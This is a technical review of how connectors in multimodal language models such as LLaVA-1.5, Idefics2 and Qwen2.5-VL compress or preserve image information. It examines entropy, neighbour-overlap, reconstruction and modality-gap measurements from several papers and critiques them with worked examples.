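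H = −Σ λⱼ log λⱼ.

If all the vectors lie along one line, a single eigenvalue equals 1 and H is 0. If they use k directions equally, k eigenvalues equal 1/k and H is log k. H is therefore higher when the vectors spread more evenly over more directions.

The exponential, exp(H), converts the entropy into a number of directions, called the effective dimension. Directions with little weight add little to it. For example, two directions with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give H = 0.33 and an effective dimension of 1.4.

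### The effect of training

Jiang and colleagues measured three connectors: a single matrix, LLaVA-1.5's two-layer perceptron, and the C-Abstractor. They measured each one after the first stage of training and again with random weights. The table also lists the effective dimensions.

| Vectors | H | Effective dimension, natural log | Effective dimension, base 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the connector | 4.84 | 126 | 29 |
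| After a trained single matrix | 2.48 | 12 | 5.6 |
| After a trained two-layer perceptron | 2.04 | 7.7 | 4.1 |
| After a trained C-Abstractor | 3.59 | 36 | 12 |
| After an untrained single matrix | 4.82 | 124 | 28 |
| After an untrained two-layer perceptron | 4.82 | 125 | 28 |
| After an untrained C-Abstractor | 7.49 | about 1,800 | 180 |

The table has two columns of effective dimensions because the paper doesn't give the base of its logarithm. The figures below assume the natural logarithm, which is more likely because it is the default in most numerical software. On that assumption, the perceptron cuts the effective dimension from 126 to about 8. With base 2, the cut would be from 29 to 4, which is still large.

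Jiang and colleagues interpret the drop as the connector removing redundant detail and keeping what the language model needs. The untrained perceptron barely changes the entropy, so the drop must come from training. They also suggest that the perceptron outperforms the single matrix because it removes more redundancy, while the matrix "merely rotates or shifts" the vectors. When they changed the training to favor patches that match word embeddings, the entropy after the perceptron fell further, to 1.00.

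### Lower entropy without any loss

The single matrix is a good test of this reading. Rotating the vectors leaves every eigenvalue unchanged, so rotation alone could not have lowered H from 4.84 to 2.48. The trained matrix must stretch some directions more than others, or the connector's constant offset must push all the vectors the same way. Both changes can be reversed as long as the matrix shrinks no direction to zero, so the effective dimension can fall from 126 to 12 while every patch embedding remains exactly recoverable.

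Suppose a set of vectors uses 100 directions equally, and a connector multiplies the component along one of them by ten. That direction now holds about half of the total squared length. H falls from 4.61 to 2.98 and the effective dimension from 100 to 20, but no information is lost, because dividing the same component by ten undoes the change. In a real model, the information in the other 99 directions could still go largely unused, because a frozen language model may hardly respond to a signal that is small relative to the rest of the vector. Entropy doesn't distinguish a faint signal from a missing one. Testing whether the patch embeddings can be recovered requires trying to reconstruct them, as Li and colleagues did.

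Jiang and colleagues write that random connectors barely change the entropy H, but the untrained C-Abstractor raised it from 4.84 to 7.49. No connector can add information about the image, so H cannot measure how much information the vectors hold. The jump also makes it unclear how strongly the trained C-Abstractor compresses. It lowers H by 1.25 compared with the patch embeddings, less than half the perceptron's drop of 2.80. But it lowers H by 3.91 compared with its own untrained version, more than the perceptron's drop of 2.79 on the same comparison.

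### The shared vector

Another weakness of the matrix C is that Jiang and colleagues did not subtract the mean. A covariance matrix usually describes how vectors vary around their average, but C also includes the average itself. A vector shared by all the image tokens therefore counts as a direction, possibly one with a very large weight.

Take the 100 equally used directions again, with vectors that average to zero, so that H = ln 100 = 4.61. Now add the same constant vector to all of them, at right angles to the 100 directions and long enough to hold 80 per cent of the total. The constant's eigenvalue is 0.8, and each of the others falls from 0.01 to 0.002:

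H = −0.8 ln 0.8 − 100 × 0.002 × ln 0.002 = 0.18 + 1.24 = 1.42.

The effective dimension drops from 100 to about 4. Nothing is lost, though, because subtracting the constant restores the original vectors exactly.

For a shared vector with any share s of the total, the same arithmetic gives

H = −s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s) + (1 − s) × H_rest,

where H_rest is the entropy of what remains once the shared vector is gone. By this formula, a shared vector with about 70 per cent of the total would be enough to turn 4.84 into 2.04, the whole drop that Jiang and colleagues found for the perceptron.

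Training could easily produce such a vector. The perceptron adds constant offsets to its outputs, and a frozen language model might respond better to image tokens that all sit in a particular region of its input space. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) removes this effect by subtracting the mean from the vectors before computing the same entropy, so that shifting the whole set does not change the result.

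### Later measurements at the connector

Wen, Lee and Choi (2026), in *Centering before Pruning*, measured the spread on both sides of the connector in two trained models, using 1,000 COCO images. They were developing a way to choose which image tokens to discard. Their "effective rank" is exp(H), computed with two differences from the earlier study. They scaled every vector to length 1, so that long vectors count no more than short ones, and they calculated it for each image separately, then averaged the results. They did not subtract the mean for these figures.

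| Model | Position | Mean cosine similarity between tokens | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Before the connector | 0.309 | 21.8 |
| | After | 0.366 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Before the connector | 0.993 | 1.06 |
| | After | 0.300 | 31.3 |

For LLaVA-1.5, Wen and colleagues also found a drop, but of only about 40 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for Jiang and colleagues. Some difference is expected before the connector, because 100 different photographs together use more directions than one. After the connector, however, the single images of Wen and colleagues have the higher figure, 13.2 compared with 7.7. This cannot happen for vectors scaled to the same length, given the same connector and similar images, because the entropy of a pooled set is never below the average entropy of its parts. The low figure of 7.7 is therefore probably due to the stage of training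 or to vector length. Jiang and colleagues measured the perceptron before the second stage and did not scale the vectors, so a minority of very long vectors could have dominated their totals.

The cosine similarities can be used to correct roughly for the shared vector. When all vectors have length 1, their mean cosine similarity is almost exactly the common vector's share, s. In LLaVA-1.5 that share is 31 per cent before the connector and 37 per cent after it, compared with 80 per cent in the worked example. Putting these values into the formula and solving for H_rest gives an effective dimension of about 35 before the connector and 21 after, again a drop of about 40 per cent. The calculation assumes that the shared vector is at right angles to the remaining variation, which may not hold. It also treats each image's average as an offset, although that average may itself describe the scene.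 Still, it suggests that LLaVA-1.5's connector concentrates the vectors in fewer directions, though much less than the fall from 126 to 8 implies.

In Qwen2.5-VL, by contrast, the patch merger raises the effective dimension from about 1 to 31, even though it outputs fewer numbers than it takes in. Before the merger, the vectors within an image are almost parallel. Wen and colleagues measured the average of each block of four patch embeddings, so these vectors are not quite the ones the merger receives. The increase doesn't mean that the merger adds information, because it can't create detail that the encoder never supplied.

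Centring does not solve the problem for Qwen. When Wen and colleagues subtracted each image's mean from the vectors before the merger, the effective dimension rose only from 1.06 to 1.73, because one of the 1,280 coordinates held 98.9 per cent of the remaining variance. When they also rescaled every coordinate to the same variance, it rose to 53.65. The same vectors can therefore have an effective dimension of about 1, 2 or 54, depending on the preparation, although each preparation is reversible if one keeps the means and scales. The choice matters less for LLaVA-1.5's image tokens, where the largest coordinate holds only 0.28 per cent of the variance.

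*Seeing Before Answering* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes a centred comparison across the connector for two video models of 7 billion parameters, LLaVA-Video and Video-LLaVA. The researchers averaged all the tokens of an image or video into one vector, subtracted the mean of 100 such vectors from each, and computed the entropy. This measures how much whole images differ from one another, but not the detail within an image, which is lost in the averaging. To predict which layer of the vision encoder would supply the most useful features, they repeated the measurement for each layer and compared it with the model's accuracy when it used that layer.

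Layers with higher entropy tended to give better answers. On ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, the correlation between accuracy and the entropy before the connector was 0.85 for LLaVA-Video and 0.63 for Video-LLaVA. After the connector, entropy varied less regularly across layers, but the highest values still fell mostly in the late layers, where accuracy was also high. The best layer was among the three with the highest entropy before the connector in 9 of 14 combinations of model and test, and among the three with the highest entropy after it in 6 of 14. The researchers concluded that the connector changes the signal without erasing it. More spread went with better performance here, whereas the comparison of connectors suggests that a connector does well by reducing spread. Both findings can be true, since this one compares encoder layers.

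### Is text more compact?

Jiang and colleagues had another reason to expect compression. They argue that text embeddings are compact and discrete, so a connector that fits images to text should produce more condensed vectors. Measurements suggest instead that text tokens are more spread out than image tokens. In *A More Word-like Image Tokenization for MLLMs*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found a mean cosine similarity of 0.038 between text tokens and 0.382 between image tokens from a perceptron connector. Text tokens are therefore nearly at right angles to one another, while image tokens point in more similar directions. Lee and colleagues attribute part of this similarity to the vision encoder, where patches of the same image become much more alike in the last layers. A connector that concentrates the vectors further, as LLaVA-1.5's does, makes them less like text in this respect.

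Text can also be compact in its intrinsic dimension, which is the number of coordinates needed to describe a position within a set of points. Points along a coiled spring spread over three directions but have an intrinsic dimension of 1, because the distance along the wire is enough to locate them. Kataiwa, Hakaze and Ohki (2025), in *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings*, found that word embeddings often have a much lower intrinsic dimension than the number of coordinates in their vectors, and that the gap grows with the size of the language model. Entropy does not detect this kind of compactness, so the results of Jiang and colleagues are not evidence for or against a match with text in intrinsic dimension.

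Mussabayev and Mussabayev (2026, *MLLM-Microscope*) estimated the intrinsic dimension of image tokens as well, using each token's distances to its two nearest neighbours. They compared LLaVA-NeXT, which has a simple connector, with OmniFusion, which has a deeper one built from transformer layers. Both models are built on the same 7-billion-parameter language model, Mistral. OmniFusion's image tokens had the higher intrinsic dimension at every layer of the language model. They also computed the share of variance along the single strongest direction, this time with the mean subtracted. This share stayed low at all layers in OmniFusion, but in LLaVA-NeXT it rose towards the middle layers and then fell. Text tokens settled at an intrinsic dimension of about 20 in both models after the first few layers.

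The higher figures for the deeper connector are similar to the result for the trained C-Abstractor, which also left its vectors more spread out than the simpler designs did. But Mussabayev and Mussabayev measured hidden states only inside the language model, not before the connector, and used only 16 questions. The two models also differ in their training data and number of image tokens, so the connector may not be the cause of the higher figures.

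## Measuring what is lost: neighbours and reconstruction

A fall in entropy doesn't prove that information was lost. In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li and colleagues tested for loss more directly in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA, Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL. Their first test checks whether images that are close neighbours before the connector remain so after it. Their second trains a network to reconstruct the patch embeddings from the image tokens. They concluded that connectors lose a good deal of information, and that the places where they lose most "reliably predict" a model's mistakes. In a footnote, they add that they use "information loss" broadly, and that some of what they measure could be rearrangement without true loss.

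### The neighbour overlap ratio

For the first test, the researchers averaged all the patch embeddings of an image into one vector and found the k other images with the closest vectors. They did the same with the image tokens. The neighbour overlap ratio of image x is the share of neighbours that appear in both lists:

R(x, k) = |N_before(x, k) ∩ N_after(x, k)| / k.

Suppose k is 3, and an image's nearest neighbours are images 4, 7 and 9 before the connector and images 4, 9 and 12 after it. Two of the three neighbours are the same, so the ratio is 0.67. The connector's score is the average of this ratio over all images. Some researchers instead divide by the number of distinct images in the two lists, as *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) does. There are four here, so the ratio would be 0.5.

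Even a connector that scrambled the images completely would score above zero, because each old neighbour would land among the k new ones with probability k/(n − 1), where n is the number of images. For 100 neighbours among 10,000 images, that is about 1 per cent.

Li and colleagues used 5,624 images from SEED-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures, 10,000 from VQAv2 and 1,131 from VizWiz. They set k to 10, 50 and 100. LLaVA and Idefics2 kept between 45 and 62 per cent of the neighbours, depending on the images and on k. The best result was 61.6 per cent, for LLaVA on VizWiz with k = 100. Qwen2.5-VL kept only 8 to 16 per cent.

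The chance level matters most for VizWiz, where 100 neighbours are a sizeable part of the collection. Qwen2.5-VL kept about 15 per cent of its neighbours there at both k = 10 and k = 100, but chance is 0.9 per cent at k = 10 and 8.8 per cent at k = 100. Its connector therefore preserves an image's closest neighbours far better than chance, but the wider neighbourhood less than twice as well as chance.

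The ratio also depends on how one compares images. For LLaVA with k = 10, it was 55 per cent using averaged vectors and straight-line distance, 49 per cent using all 576 vectors of each image compared position by position, and 38 per cent using vectors scaled to a fixed length and compared by inner product (the sum of the products of matching numbers). Li and colleagues call these differences minimal and chose the averaged vectors because they are quicker to search. But the 17-point range for LLaVA alone is wider than the gap between LLaVA and Idefics2 in the main results. Averaging also removes most of the detail about what is where in a picture, so the test is a weak measure of how well the connector preserves small text or exact positions.

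### Neighbours can change without any loss

Suppose three images lie at the points A = (0, 0), B = (2, 0) and C = (0, 3). A's nearest neighbour is B, at a distance of 2, since C is 3 away. A connector that doubles the first coordinate moves B to (4, 0), so A's nearest neighbour becomes C. B and C both still have A as their nearest neighbour, so with k = 1 the overlap ratio is 0 for A, 1 for the other two and 0.67 on average. But the connector has lost no information, because halving the first coordinate recovers the original points.

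Rotating the three points or stretching both coordinates equally would not have changed any point's neighbours. A ratio below 1 therefore shows that the connector did something other than rotate and rescale. It may, for example, have lost information or stretched the coordinates unevenly.

Hoy, Lutterbach and colleagues (2026), in *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability*, compared nearest neighbours in two sets of vectors before and after fitting a linear map between them. They took 16,384 objects in the sky that two telescope surveys had photographed, and ran the pictures through vision models from five families. On average, only 2.2 per cent of an object's ten nearest neighbours were the same in the two surveys. After they fitted a linear map from one survey's vectors to the other's, the overlap rose to 4.2 per cent on objects outside the fitting data, compared with 0.3 per cent by chance.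 The fitted maps stretched some directions much more than others. Raw overlap can therefore miss a relationship that a linear map reveals, although most neighbours still differed after the mapping.

Uneven stretching may even help a connector work. *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues, 2026) builds a connector without training on captions. It uses the 512 directions along which the patch embeddings vary most and the 512 along which the language model's word embeddings vary most. The connector maps the strongest image direction to the strongest text direction, the second to the second and so on, and multiplies each by σ_text/σ_image, the ratio of the spreads along the two directions. After the usual second stage of training, models with this connector beat the standard recipe in three of seven combinations of encoder and language model. In the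 other four, they reached 98 per cent of its score on average.

This connector is almost entirely a rotation and an uneven stretch, so it would change neighbours by design. It isn't fully reversible, because it drops half of CLIP's 1,024 directions. Models using it fell behind mainly on benchmarks that require reading text. The second training stage also lets the language model adapt to the connector's output.

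Li and colleagues tested rotations with Procrustes analysis, which finds the rotation that brings one set of points as close as possible to another. They averaged each image's vectors, reduced the averaged image tokens to the same number of dimensions as the patch embeddings by keeping the strongest directions, and then rotated them. The remaining error was 16.6 for LLaVA, 4.9 for Idefics2 and 4.4 for Qwen2.5-VL. They reasonably take this as evidence that no rigid movement recovers the original arrangement. Comparing the errors between models is not very informative, though, because they depend on the magnitude of each model's vectors. LLaVA has the largest error but also the highest neighbour overlap. A rotation also cannot undo a stretch, so the analysis can't show whether the vectors were stretched or damaged.

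### Searching for birds of the same species

Li and colleagues tested whether the reshuffling does any harm on CUB-200-2011, a collection of labelled photographs of 200 bird species. For each photograph, they searched the others for the closest vectors, once before the connector and once after it. Recall@1 is the percentage of photographs whose nearest neighbour shows the same species. Recall@5 is the percentage with at least one match among the five nearest.

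| Model | Neighbours kept | Recall@1, by distance | Recall@5, by distance | Recall@5, by inner product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 40% | 8.3 → 6.2 | 21.8 → 17.2 | 24.8 → 20.5 |
| Idefics2 | 39% | 13.1 → 10.9 | 30.8 → 25.3 | 31.0 → 25.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8% | 4.2 → 10.7 | 11.7 → 26.4 | 24.2 → 26.7 |

LLaVA and Idefics2 got worse at finding the right species after the connector, whichever way the researchers compared the vectors. Recall@5 fell by 21 per cent for LLaVA and 18 per cent for Idefics2, according to the paper's main table. The paper's text gives 41.4 and 18.8 per cent, and both figures are still in the published version. Those figures match the inner-product results in the appendix, but the 41.4 is the fall in LLaVA's Recall@1 there, from 9.46 to 5.54.

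Qwen2.5-VL's connector changed the nearest neighbours the most and more than doubled Recall@5. Li and colleagues suspect this is because the model merges patches and Alibaba trained its encoder along with the rest of the model. LLaVA's encoder stayed frozen, so its patch embeddings kept the arrangement from CLIP's training, in which similar images lie close together. The later, joint training of Qwen's encoder doesn't require that arrangement, as long as the connector can compensate for its absence.

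Most of Qwen's gain disappears, however, when the search uses inner products, with Recall@5 rising only from 24.2 to 26.7. The patch embeddings evidently already contained the information about species, but straight-line distance was a poor way to retrieve it. Wen and colleagues found that one coordinate holds almost all of the variance within a Qwen image before the merger, so straight-line distance probably reflects little else. Scaling the vectors to equal length first, as Li and colleagues did for inner products in their overlap test, would reduce that coordinate's influence. If this is right, the 8 per cent overlap for Qwen2.5-VL is between a bad list of neighbours and a good one, and a low overlap is desirable.

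The researchers also asked whether, within one model, the photographs that kept more of their neighbours did better in the search. They used the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Keeping neighbours correlated only weakly with search results after the connector, at 0.11 for both LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL and 0.28 for Idefics2. It correlated nearly as strongly with search results from before the connector, at 0.08, 0.10 and 0.23, and the connector cannot have affected those. The link probably arises because some birds are distinctive, which makes them easy to find and also lets them keep their neighbours under almost any transformation.

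### Rebuilding the patch embeddings

The second test does not depend on distances between images. For each model, Li and colleagues trained a network f to predict the original patch embeddings from the image tokens. The error for the patch at row i and column j is the squared distance between the true embedding and the prediction,

loss(x, i, j) = ‖v(i, j) − f(image tokens of x)(i, j)‖²,

and training lowers the total over all patches and images. They trained on COCO photographs for up to 30 epochs, and normalised the vectors on both sides of the connector by their mean and standard deviation. To avoid creating a new bottleneck, they gave each reconstruction network more weights than the connector it had to reverse. LLaVA's was a three-layer perceptron with 27 million weights, which the connector's 21 million only slightly undercut. The other two connectors output fewer tokens than they take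 in, so for these the researchers used transformers with 16 layers and more than 840 million weights.

| Model | Reconstruction network | Error on COCO | Error on Flickr30k | Error on VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Perceptron, 27 million weights | 0.087 | 0.097 | 0.115 |
| Idefics2 | Transformer, 844 million | 0.796 | 0.854 | 0.907 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Transformer, 843 million | 1.069 | 1.069 | 1.069 |

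Because of the normalisation, a network that ignored the image tokens and always returned the average patch embedding would have an error of at most about 1. If the researchers normalised each coordinate separately, LLaVA's error of 0.087 means that the network recovered about 91 per cent of the variation in the patch embeddings, and Idefics2's 0.796 means that it recovered about 20 per cent.

The reconstruction network for Qwen2.5-VL probably failed to train. Its error of 1.069 is worse than returning the average, and it is the same to three decimals on all five datasets tested, including the three here, which would be strange if the network had learned anything about the images. Qwen's connector must pass on some information, because the model can answer questions about images and its image tokens did better at finding birds than the patch embeddings.

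### How much of the error belongs to the reconstruction network

Li and colleagues supply the best evidence on this themselves. For LLaVA they trained three different networks to reverse the same connector:

| Network for LLaVA | VizWiz | SEED-Bench | FoodieQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer perceptron, 27 million weights | 0.050 | 0.056 | 0.051 |
| Five-layer perceptron, 39 million | 0.064 | 0.070 | 0.065 |
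| Transformer, 40 million | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.228 |

All three rows use the same image tokens, which hold the same information, yet the transformer's error is more than four times the small perceptron's. The researchers conclude that 27 million weights are enough for LLaVA. But the comparison also shows that at least three quarters of an error of 0.23 can come from the reconstruction network itself. They tested Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL only with transformers, so the errors for those models may be inflated in the same way.

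It makes sense that the perceptron does better on LLaVA. LLaVA's connector computes each image token from one patch embedding, and a perceptron that works on one token at a time is well suited to reversing this. A transformer has to learn to ignore the other 575 tokens. Qwen's merger would allow a similar shortcut, since each of its tokens depends on only four patches. A perceptron that reconstructed four patch embeddings from one token would be a fairer test than the one Li and colleagues ran. Idefics2 allows no such shortcut because its connector mixes the whole image into 64 tokens.

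Some of Idefics2's error probably reflects real loss, since its connector passes on 2.5 times fewer numbers than it receives, and its error of 0.796 is far above what the transformer left for LLaVA. We can't tell from these results how much of the error is real. The LLaVA figures add to the doubt, because the three-layer perceptron has an error of 0.050 on VizWiz in the comparison of networks but 0.115 in the comparison of models, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

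If a network can rebuild the patch embeddings, the image tokens must have contained the information, because the network had no other source. If it fails, the information may be missing or the network may be bad at finding it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate what the connector loses from what the reconstruction network fails to learn. They also warn that their measures lack a formal theory, and that the results may not carry over to models that feed image features into later layers or to models much smaller or larger than 7 to 8 billion parameters.

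An attempt to rebuild the pictures themselves was inconclusive. Li and colleagues connected LLaVA's vectors to the image decoder of Stable Diffusion, a picture-generating model, and compared the results pixel by pixel. The error was 0.213 for pictures rebuilt from the patch embeddings and 0.244 for those rebuilt from the image tokens, and both sets preserved outlines about equally well. They attribute the inconclusive result to the decoder and the small amount of training data.

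### Captions and answers

If reconstruction error tracks real loss, models should do worse on images with high error. Li and colleagues had the three models write captions and scored them with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions that people wrote for the same picture. On COCO, LLaVA scored 81.3, Idefics2 53.6 and Qwen2.5-VL 13.0, the order their reconstruction errors would predict. This is weak evidence, because the three models differ in nearly every respect, and a model that writes longer or differently worded captions can score badly on CIDEr while describing the picture well. The researchers note that Qwen2.5-VL is especially sensitive to the wording of the request.

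Comparing images within one model is more informative.

| Model | Correlation of error with CIDEr, COCO | Flickr30k | CIDEr on COCO, quarter with highest error | Quarter with lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | −0.08 | −0.10 | 74.0 | 87.0 |
| Idefics2 | −0.21 | −0.23 | 40.8 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.00 | 0.03 | 12.5 | 13.6 |

Idefics2's captions are clearly worse for images with high reconstruction error. For LLaVA, the correlation is so small that reconstruction error barely predicts the quality of any one caption, although caption scores still differ by 13 points between the best- and worst-reconstructed quarters of images. Qwen2.5-VL shows no link, which would be consistent with a reconstruction network that had learned nothing, because its errors would then vary between images for reasons that have little to do with the connector.

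Even for Idefics2, the connector may not explain the link between reconstruction error and caption quality. A crowded street is harder to caption than a cat on a sofa, and its patch embeddings are probably harder to predict too, whatever the connector does. Ruling this out would require comparing images of equal difficulty.

The test on VizWiz comes closer to that. This version of the dataset marks the region of each photograph that contains the answer, so the researchers could measure error in those patches separately from error in the rest of the picture. For LLaVA, more error in the answer region went with fewer correct answers, while more error elsewhere went with more correct answers. For Idefics2, more error in either area went with fewer correct answers. Qwen2.5-VL again showed no clear pattern. In one example, a user asks for the fifth number on a photographed object. The number is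 8, but LLaVA answers 18, and the patches showing the 8 are among the ten with the highest error in the image.

LLaVA's result is the strongest evidence in the paper that losses at the connector matter, since a picture that was hard overall would shift both correlations in the same direction. Still, the correlations are no larger than about 0.2, which is too weak to support the claim of reliable prediction. Small print could also explain part of the pattern, because it is hard to reconstruct and a language model might misread it even from perfect image tokens.

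### What simple classifiers find on either side of the connector

Researchers can also look for lost information with a linear probe, a one-layer classifier trained on a network's vectors to predict a label, such as the species of a bird. If the probe does as well after the connector as before it, the information about that label has survived in a form that is easy to read out. Unlike a search for neighbours, a probe can weight each direction separately, so it can compensate when the connector stretches some directions more than others.

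Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, trained probes for several tasks on averaged vectors from before and after the connector. The last column gives the finished model's accuracy when the researchers asked it directly.

| Model | Task | Probe before | Probe after | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Bird species | 92.2 | 87.3 | 34.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Dog breeds | 91.9 | 88.7 | 19.9 |
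| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Counting 1 to 4 objects | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 |
| BLIP-2 | Bird species | 92.0 | 93.2 | 10.0 |
| BLIP-2 | Dog breeds | 93.6 | 92.0 | 23.5 |

They concluded that the connector preserves most, if not all, of the information and that the large losses come later, in the language model. Their bird results use the same collection of photographs as Li and colleagues. On those photographs, LLaVA's Recall@5 fell by a fifth, while the probe lost 5 of its 92 points. BLIP-2's probe lost nothing on birds, even though its connector reduces the whole image to 32 vectors.

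"Most" is fair, but LLaVA's 5-point drop is not trivial, because the probe's error rate on birds rose by more than half, from 7.8 to 12.7 per cent. A probe also measures only the information covered by the labels it was trained on. LLaVA's probes scored about 50 per cent, against 25 per cent by chance, at telling whether one object was above, below, left or right of another. The score was about the same before and after the connector, so the encoder's vectors contained little of this information for the connector to lose.

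Some evidence on exact positions points the other way. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) used probes to read the coordinates of objects in charts. In all three models studied, the probes were always right on vectors from the vision encoder and less accurate at every layer of the language model. The drop could come from the connection between the two parts or from the language model's processing. One of the models, Llama 3.2, has no ordinary connector at its input. Instead, later layers of its language model attend to the image features.

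The errors of finished models also suggest that the connector is seldom the main problem. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in more than 6,000 photographs. When a model was wrong, they checked whether the hidden states of the image tokens still indicated the right answer. They estimate that this was so for 84 per cent of LLaVA's errors and 70 per cent of Qwen's, with lower bounds of 77.5 and 61 per cent. In those cases the evidence must have passed through the connector, because the language model has no other access to the picture. The encoder and the connector together account for the remaining errors. Colours and materials are easy to preserve, however, and the proportions could be different for a serial number or the labels on a chart.

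### Compressed but largely recoverable

Two results on LLaVA's connector seem to conflict. Jiang and colleagues measured a large fall in entropy, yet Li and colleagues' small network could reverse most of the connector's effect, with an error of only 0.087. Both can be true, because a reconstruction network only has to learn to reverse the stretches and shifts that lower the entropy. The low error also limits how severe the squeezing can be, since the network would have recovered most directions poorly if the connector had shrunk them almost to nothing. The two teams did not measure quite the same thing, as Jiang and colleagues tested the connector after the first stage of training and Li and colleagues used a finished model.

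For Qwen2.5-VL, the two measures conflict in the opposite direction. Wen and colleagues found that its vectors spread over more directions after the merger. The reconstruction nevertheless failed completely.

Even with a reconstruction error of only 0.087, LLaVA's connector may lose information the model needs. Suppose the patch embeddings varied equally along 100 directions and a connector erased nine of them. The error would be 0.09 whichever nine were erased. Losing the general brightness of the scene would affect few answers, but losing the thin strokes that distinguish an 8 from a 3 could make the model misread every number in a photograph it otherwise describes well.

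## Measuring the distance between image tokens and text tokens as groups

A connector can preserve an image's details and still produce vectors unlike any the language model processed during its training on text. One way to check for this is to measure the distance between the image tokens as a group and the text tokens as a group, which researchers call the modality gap.

The term "modality gap" comes from work on models like CLIP. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) showed that such models place images and texts in separate regions of their shared space, although training pulls matching pairs together. The paper gave two causes. An untrained network's outputs all fall within a narrow cone, so two separate encoders start in different places, and contrastive training then keeps them some distance apart. According to *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*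 (2025), other researchers have since attributed the gap to the contrastive loss itself, too little training, or an imbalance of information in the training pairs.

Huang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering Cross-Modal Alignment in Large Vision-Language Models with Modality Integration Rate*, found a similar gap where image tokens enter LLaVA-1.5's language model. They collected image tokens from sources including charts and scanned documents, and text tokens from news articles and computer code. They plotted these with t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together in two dimensions. Image and text tokens formed separate regions, whatever their content. A t-SNE plot distorts long distances and can't show how wide the gap is, so they also measured it at each layer of several open models. It was widest in the first layers and much narrower by the middle ones.

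### Image tokens are much longer than text tokens

Part of the gap between image and text tokens is a difference in vector length, which cosine similarity ignores. In *The Unseen Bias*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2025) measured the average length of the vectors on both sides of the connector and of the word embeddings.

| Model | Before the connector | After the connector | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
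| LLaVA-1.5 | 28.7 | 40.0 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3,484 | 56.9 | 0.86 |
| Kimi-VL | 137.9 | 4.8 | 0.85 |
| GLM-4.1V | 47.4 | 4.6 | 0.80 |

LLaVA-1.5's image tokens are 37 times as long as its word embeddings. The connectors of Kimi-VL and GLM-4.1V shorten their vectors a great deal but still leave them more than five times as long as the word embeddings. Krojer and colleagues found ratios of 10 to 100 in many of their nine combinations of encoder and language model. They also found that the longest image token in each combination owed its length to large values in all the coordinates, not to a few extreme ones.

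Length matters because each layer adds a vector to the token's vector, and the same addition turns a long vector less than a short one. If a layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles, a text token of length 1.08 turns by 43 degrees and an image token of length 40 turns by 1.4 degrees. Li, Xue and colleagues argue that image tokens therefore adapt too slowly for text tokens to attend to the relevant ones. In most of the models they tested, image tokens did change direction more slowly than text tokens. The exception was Ovis 2.5, which builds its image tokens from a fixed visual vocabulary. Its image vectors are 46 times as long as its text vectors, yet both groups turned at similar rates, so length alone doesn't determine how fast a token changes direction.

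### Calculating the Modality Integration Rate

Huang and colleagues combined the differences between the two groups into one number, the Modality Integration Rate (MIR), where lower means closer. They run 100 images and 100 pieces of text through the model, collect the hidden states of all image tokens and all text tokens at each layer, and then calculate the score in four steps:

1. Divide every vector at a layer, image and text alike, by the average length of that layer's text tokens. Text tokens then have an average length of 1, and image tokens keep their relative length.
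2. Drop outliers, meaning tokens of extreme length, by a three-standard-deviation rule.
3. Compute the Fréchet distance between the two groups, which compares their averages μ and their covariance matrices Σ:

   distance = |μ_image − μ_text|² + Tr(Σ_image + Σ_text − 2(Σ_image Σ_text)^½).

4. Add up the distances over all layers and take the logarithm.

With vectors of only one number each, the distance becomes

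(difference of means)² + (difference of standard deviations)².

If the image tokens have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and the text tokens have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the distance is (3 − 1)² + (2 − 1)² = 5. The distance is zero when both the means and the standard deviations match.

The distance is very sensitive to token length. Suppose the image tokens were copies of the text tokens, pointing in the same directions but c times as long. The distance would then be (c − 1)² times the text tokens' mean squared length. That mean is at least 1 after the scaling, so for c = 37 the distance would be at least 1,296. Huang and colleagues kept the length difference on purpose, because the sum in each layer carries it forward and it affects how the vectors change direction.

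The choice of scaling also affects the finding that the gap narrows with depth. Without the first step, which divides by the length of the text vectors, the distance falls and then rises, ending higher at the last layer than at the first. The researchers regard this as an artefact, since image tokens in the last layer lie closer to the embeddings of fitting words than those in the first. But text vectors tend to grow longer from layer to layer, so dividing by their length shrinks the measured distance even where image tokens barely change. In a model with 0.5 billion parameters, Suharitdamrong and colleagues found that text tokens change most in the early layers and image tokens in the later ones. Some of the early narrowing may therefore come from changes in the text tokens.

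### Following benchmark scores as training data grows

Huang and colleagues designed MIR to evaluate a model after the first stage of training, before the compute-intensive second stage. They trained the connector of LLaVA-1.5-7B on different amounts of data, up to 1.8 million captioned images, then put every version through the same second stage. Exact figures are in the supplement to the conference version, *Deciphering Cross-Modal Alignment in Large Vision-Language Models via Modality Integration Rate* (2025).

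| Training examples | MIR | Average score on 7 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5.041 | 56.5 |
| 200,000 | 4.477 | 58.1 |
| 400,000 | 3.576 | 59.5 |
| 600,000 | 3.245 | 59.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.133 | 59.6 |
| 1,400,000 | 3.131 | 59.8 |
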